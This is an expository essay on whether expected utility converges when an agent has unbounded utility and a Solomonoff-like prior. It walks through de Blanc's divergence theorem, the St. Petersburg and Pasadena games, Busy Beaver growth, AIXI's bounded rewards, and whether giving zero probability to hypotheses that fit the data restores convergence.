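# Assigning zero probability to hypotheses consistent with the data, and what this does to expected-utility comparisons

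## Hypotheses, priors and expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the outcomes are uncertain. The agent lists the ways the world might be, gives each a probability, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. This works when the list is short. When the list is infinite and there is no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, the average may not exist, and the options then have no ranking. One proposed remedy is to assign probability zero to some possibilities that the agent's observations don't rule out. To evaluate this remedy, we need some definitions from epistemology, a little about infinite sums, and one fact about computer programs.

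### Hypotheses and evidence

Imagine a machine with an endless row of buttons, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each button, when pressed, makes the machine print a whole number. A *hypothesis* is a complete account of how outcomes depend on choices, so here it is a rule that fixes what every button would print. Four examples:

- Constant: every button prints 2.
- Double: every button prints twice its own number.
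- Countdown: every button prints 3 minus its own number, or 0 where that would be negative.
- Seven: every button prints 7.

Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) used almost exactly this setting, in which an agent has tested an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers on finitely many inputs. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) moved to an agent that acts repeatedly, where each hypothesis must specify the response to every possible sequence of actions.

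Suppose the agent presses button 1 and the machine prints 2. Constant, Double and Countdown all agree with that result, so they are *consistent with the data*, but Seven is not. Infinitely many other rules are also consistent, because any rule that has button 1 print 2 fits the data, whatever the remaining buttons print.

The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees the evidence. Suppose the agent began with 0.4 for Constant and 0.2 for each of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides the standard rule for updating on evidence into two steps: set the probability of every possibility incompatible with the evidence to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Seven's probability falls to 0. The other three summed to 0.8, so the agent divides each by 0.8 and gets 0.5 for Constant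 and 0.25 each for Double and Countdown. Constant is still twice as probable as Double, which is reasonable because the test did not distinguish between them.

Bayes' rule puts the same procedure in one line. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. In the machine example P(E | H) is always 1 or 0, because each hypothesis settles what button 1 prints. A hypothesis that left the output partly to chance would have a value in between, and evidence could then make it less probable without refuting it.

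### Utility and the weighted sum

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number that measures how good the outcome is, or how strongly the agent prefers it. Let the utility of a printed number be that number. The agent must now choose between buttons 2 and 3.

| Option | Constant (0.5) | Double (0.25) | Countdown (0.25) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.25 |
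| Press button 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2.5 |

To get the last column, multiply each utility by the probability at the head of its column and add across the row. For an option a,

EU(a) = Σ P(h) × U(a, h),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses h, and U(a, h) is the utility of choosing a if h is true. Button 3 comes out ahead.

Expected-utility comparisons depend on the sizes of the utilities, not only their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who expects rain with probability 0.6 and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. If the utilities are 5 for being dry but encumbered, 0 for being wet and 10 for being dry and free, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4.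 A single very large utility can therefore decide a comparison even when its probability is small.

A utility function is *unbounded* if there is no finite limit on the size of the utilities it assigns. Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that unbounded utility is compatible with the standard axiom that rules out infinite utilities. The machine, for example, prints only finite numbers, but there is no largest number it might print.

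### When the sum has no end

The sum always has a value with three hypotheses, but it may not with infinitely many. The oldest illustration is the St. Petersburg game. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713, and his cousin Daniel published a treatment of it in 1738 in the journal of the Imperial Academy at St. Petersburg. In the modern version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins a prize worth 2^n units of utility.

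The probability of a first head on toss n is 2^-n, so each possible length of the game adds 2^-n × 2^n = 1 to the expected utility. A version that stops after ten tosses has an expected utility of 10, and one that stops after a thousand has an expected utility of 1,000. With no limit on the number of tosses, the sum diverges to infinity. Every prize is still finite, and the player wins 4 or less with probability 3/4.

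Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli dealt with the original version, in which the prizes were money, by observing that each extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many. But if the utility function is unbounded, one can always raise the prizes until the utilities themselves double at each step, and the problem returns. A ceiling on utility prevents this. If nothing is worth more than 2^20 units (about a million), the first twenty terms contribute 1 each, all the later ones together contribute 1, and the game is worth 21.

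Expected utility can converge even when the utility function is unbounded. If the prize is 1.5^n instead of 2^n, the prizes still grow without limit, but the terms of the sum become 0.75, 0.75², 0.75³ and so on, which add up to 3. The sum converges only if the probabilities shrink fast enough to offset the growth in utility.

Hájek and Smithson noticed that an option has infinite expected utility if an agent gives any positive probability to the claim that it leads to a St. Petersburg game, since any positive number times infinity is infinity. Only a probability of exactly zero blocks this. Options with infinite expected utility are hard to compare. In Colyvan's Petrograd game, for example, the player always wins one unit more than in the St. Petersburg game, so it is plainly the better game, but the two have the same infinite expectation.

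Losses bring a further difficulty. In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, the player wins 2^n/n units if the first head comes on an odd toss and pays 2^n/n if it comes on an even one. The terms of the expected utility are then

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

The sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... approaches ln 2, about 0.69. If each positive term is instead followed by two negative ones (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + ...), the sum approaches half of that. By Riemann's rearrangement theorem, the same terms can be reordered to approach any total. The positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative ones alone to minus infinity, so one can add positive terms until the running total exceeds a chosen target, then negative terms until it falls below, and repeat to get closer and closer to the target.

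Nover and Hájek asked their readers to imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards, which somebody drops and picks up in a different order. This doesn't change the game, so it should not change the game's value. The argument applies at least as strongly to hypotheses. An agent might list its hypotheses in the order of the programs that describe them, but a different programming language would give a different order, and nothing about the decision favours one language over another.

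The condition that removes the ambiguity is *absolute convergence*. Replace each utility by its size, ignoring the sign, and require that

Σ P(h) × |U(a, h)|

be finite. When it is, the expected utility is the same in every order of summation. The Pasadena game fails the test, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. A sum can also fail more badly than that. If infinitely many of its terms are of size 1 or more, no order whatever gives it a finite total.

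### Numbers that outgrow every program

When an agent considers hypotheses that a computer could in principle calculate, the utilities across those hypotheses can grow faster than any function a program could compute.

A function is *computable* if a program, with unlimited time and memory, can work out its values. It is *total* if the program halts with an answer for every input. A *partial* function may be undefined at some inputs, where the program runs forever. For example, a program could take a whole number from 2 upwards and search for the next larger even number that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether this program ever halts, though Goldbach in effect conjectured in 1742 that it never does.

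A computable hypothesis about the machine has to be a total function, since it must specify what every button prints. Programs are finite pieces of text, so one can number them all, but no program can pick out exactly those that halt on every input. An agent can still give every computable hypothesis a positive probability, as de Blanc's 2009 example of a prior shows. The prior gives program number i the weight 2^-i if it computes a total function and zero otherwise, adds the weights of programs that compute the same function, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Each computable hypothesis then has a probability of at least 2^-i for any program i that computes it. Such a prior has a *computable lower bound*, meaning a positive function, calculable by a program, that the probability of each hypothesis never falls below.

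Let B(n) be the largest number that any halting program of at most n characters prints when run without input. B eventually exceeds every total computable function f. Given a program that computes f, we can write n into its text and add an instruction to print f(n) + 1. The new program's length is a fixed number of characters plus the number of digits in n. Because a number has few digits compared with its size (a million has seven), this length is less than n once n is large enough. B(n) then covers the new program, so B(n) is at least f(n) + 1. Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* gives a proof of this form for running times instead of outputs.

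B is therefore not computable, since otherwise it would have to exceed itself. The result also holds for the first n programs in a list ordered by length, rather than all programs up to n characters, because a program's length is easy to calculate from its place in the list.

Rado (1962) devised the best-known function of this kind, the Busy Beaver function. A Turing machine is a minimal idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and one version of the function gives the largest number of steps that such a machine with n internal states can take before halting. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fifth is 47,176,870, which required establishing whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The sixth is unknown, but it is larger than a tower of powers 2^2^2^…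 whose height is the value of another such tower, of 65,536 twos.

If a prior's probabilities have a computable lower bound, that bound can only shrink at a computable rate. If some hypotheses imply utilities that grow like B, which outgrows every computable function, the probabilities cannot shrink fast enough to compensate. De Blanc used this argument to show that no option has a well-defined expected utility for an agent with such a prior and a suitably unbounded utility function.

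### Four kinds of zero

De Blanc briefly mentions, as one possible solution, that perhaps an agent should not consider all computable environments, which amounts to giving some of them probability zero. But a probability of zero can mean very different things, and arguments about one meaning do not automatically apply to another.

A zero may record a refutation. Seven had a probability of 0.2 until button 1 printed 2, and the evidence then removed it.

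A zero probability may instead mean that the hypothesis contradicts itself. For example, no rule could make button 2 print a number that is both even and odd. The axioms of probability require zero for a claim that is true in no possible case, even without any evidence.

Continuous quantities produce another kind of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who knows nothing about a coin's bias and spreads its probability evenly over all values from 0 to 1. The probability that the bias lies between 0.49 and 0.51 is then 0.02, but the probability that it is exactly 0.5 is 0, because a single point has zero length. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a radium atom that decays at precisely noon. Such events can happen, and an agent who gives them probability 0 need not think they are impossible. Ordinary real-number probabilities cannot be positive for every one of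 uncountably many possibilities. The agent can still become confident, after many tosses, that the coin's bias is very close to 0.5.

Finally, an agent may assign probability zero to a hypothesis that involves no contradiction and fits everything observed so far. Suppose it had given Double probability zero from the start, and kept it there after button 1 printed 2. Double would then be an *excluded hypothesis*. The zero comes from the prior alone, not from logic or the evidence. The number of computable hypotheses doesn't force it either, because one can number the programs and use weights such as 2^-i to give each a positive probability. The zero violates the proposed norm of *regularity*, which requires every possibility to receive positive probability.

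What happens to choice, and to rational belief, if an agent may exclude hypotheses in this way?

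## Why expected utility diverges when every computable hypothesis counts

De Blanc's 2007 proof that expected utility diverges depends on a few assumptions, and assigning some hypotheses probability zero violates one of them.

### What the theorem assumes

For the machine with the endless row of buttons, let I be the set of buttons the agent has tested, and let h be the true rule. S_I is the set of all total computable functions that agree with h on every button in I. After button 1 prints 2, for example, S_I includes Constant, Double and Countdown. The agent's hypotheses must include all of S_I and may also include uncomputable rules.

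Testing does little to narrow S_I. If we take any total computable function and replace its values at the tested buttons with what the machine printed, the resulting function belongs to S_I. So after any finite number of tests, every computable pattern of behaviour on the untested buttons is still possible.

Each member of S_I must have a positive probability, and these probabilities must have a computable lower bound. To state this exactly, number all programs, including those that never halt, and write φ_n for the function that program n computes. There must be a computable function p̄ that returns a rational number for every n, such that

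0 < p̄(n) ≤ p(φ_n) whenever φ_n belongs to S_I.

The probabilities p themselves need not be computable.

Finally, there must be a computable function Ū, unbounded in absolute value, with |Ū(n)| ≤ |U(n)| for every number n the machine might print. The utility function U can be uncomputable, be zero for most numbers, and grow very slowly. For example, the assumption holds if the utility of a printed number is how many digits it has.

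Given all this, the theorem concerns any untested button k, and it states that the series

EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k)),

summed over all hypotheses f, does not converge. A tested button is different. If every hypothesis the agent still holds agrees with the data, pressing button 1 again is worth exactly U(2). A computable utility function serves as its own lower bound, so de Blanc could add a corollary: a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

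A rough calculation shows that utilities can grow much faster than probabilities shrink. Suppose programs are texts in an alphabet of 100 characters, listed in order of length, and p̄(n) = 2^-n. A program of 100 characters comes no later than about place 10^200, so its hypothesis has a probability of at least about 2^-(10^200). A utility of 2^(10^200), which has about 3 × 10^199 digits, is therefore enough for the hypothesis to contribute about 1 to the expected utility. But 100 characters are plenty for a rule on which button 1 prints 2 and every other button prints 9^9^9^9. The number of digits in 9^9^9^9 is itself a number with over 369 million digits. If utility equals the printed number, this hypothesis alone contributes vastly more than 1.

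The theorem requires infinitely many huge terms, because a single one does not make a series diverge. The proof gets them by using functions that grow faster than any computable function.

### The proof, step by step

Let k be an untested button, and let B(x) be the largest number that any of the programs 0 to x returns on input k, ignoring programs that never halt on k. B is closely related to the Busy Beaver function.

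The lemma is that B exceeds every total computable function f infinitely often. The earlier argument from program lengths gives a stronger result, that B stays above f from some point on. De Blanc instead used Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can use its own number. If the lemma were false for some f, adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F greater than B everywhere. But some program, with number m, ignores its input and returns F(m), so B(m) is at least F(m), which is a contradiction.

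The next step turns large numbers into hypotheses. De Blanc defined a map G that takes the number of any program n and returns the number of a new program, which works as follows:

- On a tested button, print what the machine printed.
- On any other button, run program n on input k, wait for its answer, and then print the smallest y for which |Ū(y)| is at least that answer.

If utility is the printed number, y is the number program n returns. If utility is the printed number's digit count and program n returns 100, y is 1 followed by 99 zeros. The search for y always succeeds because Ū is unbounded. If utility grows slowly, the machine only has to print longer numbers.

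So if program n halts on k, program G(n) computes a hypothesis that fits all the data and has a utility of at least φ_n(k) in size. For each j, let u_j be the one of programs 0 to j that attains the maximum B(j), and let f_j be the hypothesis that G(u_j) computes. The utility of f_j at button k is then at least B(j) in size.

To bound how small the probability of f_j can be, let q(x) be the largest value of 1/p̄(G(y)) for y from 0 to x, rounded up to a whole number. The function q is computable because p̄ and G are, and it never decreases. A chain of five inequalities then holds for infinitely many j.

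| Inequality | Reason |
|---|---|
| size of U(f_j(k)) ≥ B(j) | G picked an output with at least this much utility |
| B(j) ≥ q(j) | the lemma, for infinitely many j |
| q(j) ≥ q(u_j) | q never decreases, and u_j is at most j |
| q(u_j) ≥ 1/p̄(G(u_j)) | the definition of q |
| 1/p̄(G(u_j)) ≥ 1/p(f_j) | p̄ is positive and no greater than p |

Together they imply that the size of U(f_j(k)) is at least 1/p(f_j). Multiplying by p(f_j) shows that f_j's term in the expected utility has size at least 1.

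The argument uses the positive probability of f_j in the last line of the table and in the multiplication that follows. The earlier lines would hold for any positive computable p̄, whatever the agent believed. But if p(f_j) is zero, then 1/p(f_j) is undefined, and the term is zero however large its finite utility is.

De Blanc left one small step to the reader. Different values of j might pick out the same hypothesis, so infinitely many values of j might not give infinitely many terms. But B(j) grows without limit, and so must the numbers that the hypotheses f_j print at button k, which means that infinitely many of these hypotheses are different. The series therefore has infinitely many distinct terms of size 1 or more, and it cannot converge in any order.

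A steeper prior would not make expected utility converge. Since 1,000 × q(x) and 2^x × q(x) are also computable, B exceeds each of them infinitely often. The terms therefore have no upper limit, even if p̄(n) falls like 2^-(2^n) or at any other computable rate.

Comparing two untested buttons by summing the differences between their utilities, instead of the utilities themselves, does not avoid the divergence either. In the hypotheses that G builds, the two utilities cancel because all untested buttons print the same number. But G can be changed slightly so that its hypotheses print the large number at button k and 0 at every other untested button. The difference in utility is then at least B(j) minus the fixed size of U(0), and the same chain of inequalities gives infinitely many large terms in the series of differences.

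### A gap in the argument

Readers of de Blanc's 2007 paper noticed that he mistakenly wrote that G(n) gives a member of S_I for every n. He had observed that program G(n) computes a total function as long as program n halts on k, but many programs never halt on k. For those n, G(n) runs forever on every untested button, so the function it computes is partial and doesn't count as a hypothesis.

The lower bound p̄ has to be positive only where φ_n belongs to S_I, and elsewhere it may be zero or negative. If p̄(G(y)) is zero for some program y that never halts, then 1/p̄(G(y)) is undefined, and so is q from that point on.

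The agent need not also give positive probability to partial functions if we redefine q(x) as the largest value of 1/p̄(G(y)), rounded up, among those y up to x for which p̄(G(y)) is positive, or as 1 if there are none. A program can check whether a rational number is positive, so the new q is total and computable, and the lemma applies to it. B counts only programs that halt on k, so every u_j halts on k. Each f_j is therefore in S_I and has positive p̄, so the definition of q takes it into account. Some programs that never halt may also have positive p̄ and make q larger than necessary, but B still overtakes q because it overtakes every computable function.

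The repair requires only that the programs chosen for the divergent terms halt. Nobody has to decide which programs halt or be able to identify the chosen ones.

### Sequences of actions and perceptions

In the 2009 version, where the agent acts repeatedly, de Blanc called each response from the environment a *perception*. The agent compares *policies*, which are rules for choosing each action based on the history. The utility function applies to the complete infinite sequence of perceptions.

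An infinite sequence of perceptions is harder to handle than the single printed number, because a program can read only finitely many perceptions before it answers. De Blanc therefore called a utility function *computably unbounded from above* if there is a computable partial function U_L on finite strings of perceptions with two properties. First, whenever U_L gives a value for a string, every infinite sequence that begins with that string and fits the history so far has at least that much utility. Second, the values of U_L have no upper limit. So for any number m, some finite string of perceptions guarantees utility above m, and a program can certify that it does.

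A program that searched for such a run by trying the strings one at a time could get stuck, since U_L may run forever on some strings. De Blanc instead listed all pairs of a string and a number of steps, and ran U_L on each string for only that many steps. Any string on which U_L halts eventually gets enough steps. This yields a total computable function that returns, for each m, a string worth at least m.

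The rest follows the earlier proof. For each program that halts, G constructs an environment that outputs a fixed sequence of perceptions, consisting of the history so far, then a string whose utility is at least the program's output, then padding. These environments don't depend on the agent's actions, so the same enormous utilities appear in the sum for every policy. The gap from 2007 also reappears, because the lower bound on probabilities may take any value for programs that compute no total environment. The same repair works here.

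De Blanc also made the role of the evidence explicit. Each environment in the construction gives the observed history probability 1, so by Bayes' rule its own probability is at least as large after the observations as before. So learning more does not shrink the dangerous terms. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* gives a complementary result. For any evidence E of positive probability,

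Σ P(h | E) × |U(h)| ≤ (1/P(E)) × Σ P(h) × |U(h)|.

If the sum on the right is finite, so is the sum on the left. Therefore, if an agent's expected utilities fail to converge absolutely after an observation, they also failed to do so under its prior.

The 2009 version also distinguishes infinite results from undefined ones. If the utility function is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of a policy is either +∞ or undefined. It is +∞ if, for instance, no outcome has negative utility, since nothing offsets the infinitely many positive terms. If the function is computably unbounded from below, the result is −∞ or undefined, and if it is unbounded in both directions, the result is undefined. A value of +∞ is little more useful to an agent than an undefined one, because every policy gets the same +∞.

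### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

De Blanc presented the theorem as a result about agents with a "Solomonoff-like prior". In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed giving weight to every hypothesis a computer could express, with more weight for simpler ones. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses such weights to choose actions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as assigning a probability to each computable environment and reward function, with simpler ones exponentially more likely.

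The usual weight is 2^-K, where K is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it in a language whose programs mark their own endings. K is not computable, since a shorter program might always turn up. But any program for the environment is at least K long, so 2 to the minus that program's length is a computable lower bound on the weight. De Blanc asked for a computable lower bound instead of computable probabilities because Solomonoff's prior has only the lower bound. Solomonoff's prior also covers programs that stop giving predictions partway, because no algorithm can sort them from the rest, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain for the general case in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

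AIXI thus has the kind of prior the theorem requires, but not the kind of utility function. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), the agent maximises its total reward over a finite lifetime, with a finite set of possible perceptions. There are only finitely many possible histories, so the total has a maximum. In the version with an infinite lifetime, rewards come from a finite set and the agent multiplies the reward at each time by a discount factor. The discount factors have a finite sum, so the total reward is again bounded.

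Discounting alone doesn't guarantee convergence. If a perception can be any whole number and the reward equals that number, the next reward could be arbitrarily large, and discounting only multiplies it by a fixed factor. The agent's expected utility converges because its individual rewards are bounded as well as discounted.

Wyeth and Hutter's contribution is to let AIXI pursue many other utility functions, provided they are *continuous*, meaning that as more of a history is fixed, the range of utilities still possible must narrow to the utility of the complete history. They require this because an optimal policy may not exist without it, not because of de Blanc's theorem. For example, suppose an agent gets a one-time reward of 1 − 1/t for first taking a certain action at time t. The agent always does better by waiting one more step, but if it waits forever it gets no reward.

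Continuity nonetheless rules out the divergence when there are finitely many possible actions and perceptions. Suppose utility is unbounded. Then at least one possible first step leaves it unbounded, as does at least one step after that, and so on. Following those steps forever gives an infinite history along which the range of utilities still possible is unbounded at every step, so the utility function is not continuous. A continuous utility function is therefore bounded, and the expected utilities converge. De Blanc's definition of a computable utility function on infinite sequences implies continuity, so with finitely many perceptions every computable utility function is bounded.

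The 2009 theorem therefore applies in two kinds of cases, those with infinitely many possible perceptions, like the numbers on the machine, and those with a discontinuous utility function. As an example of the second kind, suppose an agent can see only red or green. It values a history by the number of reds before the first green, and values an endless run of reds at 0. A program can compute the utility as soon as a green appears, and the utility has no upper limit, so the utility function is computably unbounded from above. Under a prior like Solomonoff's, every policy then has infinite expected utility.

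### Is the computable lower bound a fair assumption?

Some readers have objected that the theorem depends on an odd requirement. For every n, a program must supply a minimum probability that φ_n would have if it were a hypothesis, even before anyone knows whether it is one. For example, a proposed rule might make every untested button print the number that some other program returns. If that other program never halts, there is no rule, but p̄ must still return a minimum probability.

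The objection is correct that the proof depends on p̄ returning an answer for every program. If p̄ had to return an answer only for programs that compute members of S_I, it might run forever on some program that G produces, and q would be undefined from there on. The lemma covers only total functions, so the proof would fail. The conclusion would fail too, because positive probability alone does not force divergence. For example, if utility equals the printed number, an agent could give program n the weight 2^-n / (1 + M_n), where M_n is the largest number the program prints on the first n buttons. Every hypothesis would then keep a positive probability, and the expected utilities would converge.

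The requirement may still be reasonable. A prior meets it whenever the agent scores a hypothesis by the text of a program, as with Solomonoff's weights or de Blanc's example of 2^-i. An agent that keeps every probability positive can violate the requirement only by making some probabilities fall faster than any computable function of the program's number. Someone who thinks simplicity should settle prior probabilities has no obvious reason to do that, so the theorem is a real problem for them.

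### Utilities defined on perceptions

The 2009 paper defines utility on perception sequences, which De Blanc called perhaps its most philosophically questionable assumption. It is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of family and friends and not about the family and friends themselves. The 2007 version has the same feature, since utility there depends only on the printed number.

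Converting a utility function over outcomes into one over perceptions doesn't show that the theorem applies to it. The conversion assigns each perception sequence the expected utility of the outcomes it indicates, on the grounds that perceptions are all the evidence an agent has about outcomes. The new function need not be computably unbounded, and it may not even exist, because the expectation that defines it is another infinite sum and can diverge.

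The proof uses perceptions to let G construct, for any number m, a computable hypothesis that agrees with the data and implies a utility of at least m. This is easy when utility depends on perceptions, since the hypothesis only has to produce the right ones. Suppose instead that the agent cares about how many people live happily, whether or not it ever observes them, and that its utility function has no upper bound. A program can describe a world that produces exactly the observed history and also contains m happy people in a place the agent will never see. If the agent gives every such world positive probability, with a computable lower bound, the same inequalities hold.

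So the argument extends to any utility function for which a program can construct data-consistent worlds of arbitrarily large value. It does not extend to every unbounded utility function over outcomes, because G cannot be built if no program can find worlds of ever larger value. De Blanc's 2009 paper states that without perception-based utility, convergence will depend on the particular utility function, and that the argument may generalise to a larger class.

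### The ways out

One of the four responses de Blanc listed is to change what the utility function applies to. Another is to use an uncomputable utility function, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of the perception sequence. This function is unbounded but has no unbounded computable lower bound, so the theorem does not apply to it. De Blanc stated that any policy's expected utility is finite under this function.

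If utility is the complexity of what the agent observes, whether expected utility converges depends on the prior. With weights of 2^-i it converges, at least for computable policies, because the complexity of what environment number i produces grows no faster than a multiple of log i, which is tiny next to 2^i. With weights of 2^-K it diverges. Consider environments that repeatedly show the agent the same whole number with L binary digits. There are about 2^L such numbers, and each has a complexity of at most about L + 2 log L, with logarithms to base 2. Each environment therefore has a weight of at least about 2^-L/L², up to a constant factor. Multiplying this by a utility of about L and by the 2^L numbers gives a joint contribution of at least a constant times 1/L. Summed over all L, these contributions are a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Expected utility can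 therefore diverge even when the utility function is uncomputable and the theorem does not apply.

A bounded utility function guarantees convergence, and de Blanc thought it might be the simplest approach.

The remaining response is to use a smaller hypothesis space, though de Blanc did not say which environments to leave out. Every excluded hypothesis contributes zero, so excluding the right ones can remove all the terms of size 1 or more. The proof implies that excluding finitely many is never enough, because infinitely many such terms would remain. The agent therefore has to give probability zero to infinitely many hypotheses that fit everything it has observed, and among the ones it keeps, probabilities must shrink faster than utilities grow.

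## When excluding hypotheses restores convergence

In 2011, a reader who found the proof in de Blanc's 2007 paper hard to follow tried to construct a counterexample instead. The construction doesn't refute the paper, but its sums converge because it assigns zero probability to hypotheses that fit the data.

### A failed counterexample

The example uses an infinite list of hypotheses f_1, f_2, f_3 and so on. If f_i is true, button k prints

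f_i(k) = (2(1 − 2^-k))^i.

Under f_3, for instance, button 1 prints 1, button 2 prints 1.5^3 = 3.375, and button 3 prints 1.75^3, or about 5.36. (De Blanc's machine prints only whole numbers, but rounding these down would not affect the argument.) Utility equals the printed number, and f_i has probability 3/4^i, so the probabilities sum to 1.

No button prints more than 2^i under f_i, so f_i contributes at most 3/4^i × 2^i = 3/2^i to any expected utility, and all the contributions together come to at most 3. The exact value is

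EU(k) = 3(2^k − 1)/(2^k + 1),

which is 1 for button 1, 1.8 for button 2, about 2.33 for button 3, and closer and closer to 3 after that. The agent can rank any two buttons. It has no best choice, because each button is slightly better than the one before, but that is a different problem from divergence.

This example is consistent with the theorem, even though its utility function is computable and unbounded, because the theorem also requires a positive probability for every total computable function that fits the data. Suppose the agent has tested button 1 and seen it print 1, as it does under every f_i. The rule on which button 1 prints 1 and every other button prints 9^9^9^9 also fits that result, but the example gives it probability zero.

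De Blanc's definition fixes the set of hypotheses once the data are given, but the reader had treated it as a free choice. The reader eventually conceded when a commenter described a function that matches f_4 on every tested button and differs from it on the rest. No matter which buttons the agent has tested, the data can't rule out this function without also ruling out f_4.

Another commenter concluded that an unbounded utility function is safe from the theorem if an agent may assign probability zero to hypotheses whose only support is that no observation has ruled them out. The commenter's example was the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on October 21, 2011. Assigning zero to such hypotheses makes the sums converge in this example, but not in every case. The conditions for convergence follow from de Blanc's proof and elementary facts about infinite sums.

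### What an exclusion has to remove

Suppose an agent starts with probabilities p over all the hypotheses consistent with its data, excludes a set X of them, and scales up the rest to sum to 1. The expected utility of option a then converges absolutely exactly when

Σ p(h) × |U(a, h)|, summed over the hypotheses not in X,

is finite. The scaling multiplies every term by the same factor, so it makes no difference.

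Excluding finitely many hypotheses never restores convergence, and excluding infinitely many may not either. For example, if utility is the printed number and the agent excludes every rule under which button 2 prints an even number, de Blanc's construction still works with odd numbers.

An agent can even exclude almost everything and fail. In the 2011 example we can keep exactly the same hypotheses and change only their probabilities:

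| Probability of f_i | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 | Later buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4^i | 1 | 1.8 | 2.33 | approach 3 |
| 1/2^i | 1 | 3 | 7 | finite, but grow without limit |
| (2/3)^i / 2 | 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

In the last row, f_i has probability (1/2)(2/3)^i, and button 2 prints 1.5^i. Each hypothesis therefore adds exactly 1/2 to the expected utility of button 2, just as each possible length of the St. Petersburg game adds 1. All three priors are computable and exclude the same hypotheses.

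In an even smaller class, convergence depends on how the agent weights the hypotheses. For each positive whole number m, let h_m be the rule that tested buttons print what they have already printed and every other button prints m. If button 1 has printed 2, Constant belongs to this class and Double and Countdown don't. An agent who gives h_m the probability 2^-m gets an expected utility of 2 for every untested button. An agent who weights h_m by the length of the shortest program that prints m gets a divergent sum, because many enormous numbers have short programs.

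*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* describes a class of this second type in which the utility comes from lives rather than printed numbers. A program reproduces everything the agent has observed so far, then simulates one long, happy human life m↑↑↑m times. In Knuth's arrow notation, two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s with that many levels.

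Such a program needs a fixed C bits plus about log m bits to specify m, so its weight is roughly 2^-C/m. The expected number of lives is then 2^-C times the sum of (m↑↑↑m)/m. The first two terms of that sum are 1 and 2, and the third is too large to write in digits. C is huge because the program has to contain the agent's whole past experience, but it is the same for every m, so the sum still diverges. The argument requires only a single template with a blank for m, not Busy Beaver numbers or a rich set of hypotheses.

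De Blanc's own proof likewise uses only one family of hypotheses. Suppose that, for every program n that halts on input k, the agent keeps some hypothesis whose utility at button k is at least the output of program n. Suppose also that this hypothesis has probability at least r(n), where r is positive and computable. The chain of inequalities then still holds, so excluding every hypothesis outside the family does not restore convergence.

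The original 2011 prior fails the second of these conditions. It gives a hypothesis with utility N a probability of at most 3/N². To stay below that bound for every halting program, r(n) would have to shrink as fast as the programs' outputs grow, and no positive computable function does. So it matters whether the prior lowers a hypothesis's probability based on the size of the numbers it implies or only on the length of its description.

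### Classes that converge under every prior

For a given option, expected utility converges under every probability distribution over a class of hypotheses exactly when the option's utilities in that class are bounded. If no utility exceeds M in absolute value, neither does the expected utility. If the utilities are unbounded, we can choose hypotheses with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on in absolute value, and give them probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Each contributes at least 1/2 in absolute value, so the sum does not converge. The remaining half of the probability can be distributed over the rest of the class.

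A finite class always has a ceiling if its hypotheses are deterministic, meaning that each one specifies exactly what every button prints. But a single nondeterministic hypothesis can make expected utility diverge. For example, an agent might be certain that button 2 makes the machine play a St. Petersburg game and print the prize.

The ceiling can differ between options, and the agent can set it without referring to utilities. *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) introduced the case of a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. It also raised the question of whether a prior should penalise computations that need a lot of time and space. A strict version of this penalty would exclude every rule that takes more than t(k) steps to produce the output of button k, for some fixed function t.

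Printing a digit takes at least one step, so button k can then print no more than t(k) digits. With t(k) = 1,000k, for example, button 2 prints at most 2,000 digits. Only finitely many numbers have t(k) digits or fewer, so one of them has the largest utility. The expected utility of every button therefore converges for every prior on this class and every utility function, computable or not.

*Pascal's Mugging* says that assigning lower probability to hypotheses that require more computation solves the problem, but calls this a hack and doubts that such hypotheses really are less probable. If they are, perhaps the agent should believe that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since that takes less space to compute. A strict limit on computation is worse, because if real galaxies exceed the limit, the agent gives them zero probability and no evidence can change its mind.

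Limits on computing time also fail for agents that act repeatedly. The agent described earlier sees only red or green, values a history by the number of reds before the first green, and values endless red at 0. For each program n, there is an environment that runs one step of the program before each perception, showing red while it is still running and green once it halts. If program n halts after T steps, the utility is about T. If it never halts, the agent sees red forever, so the utility is 0.

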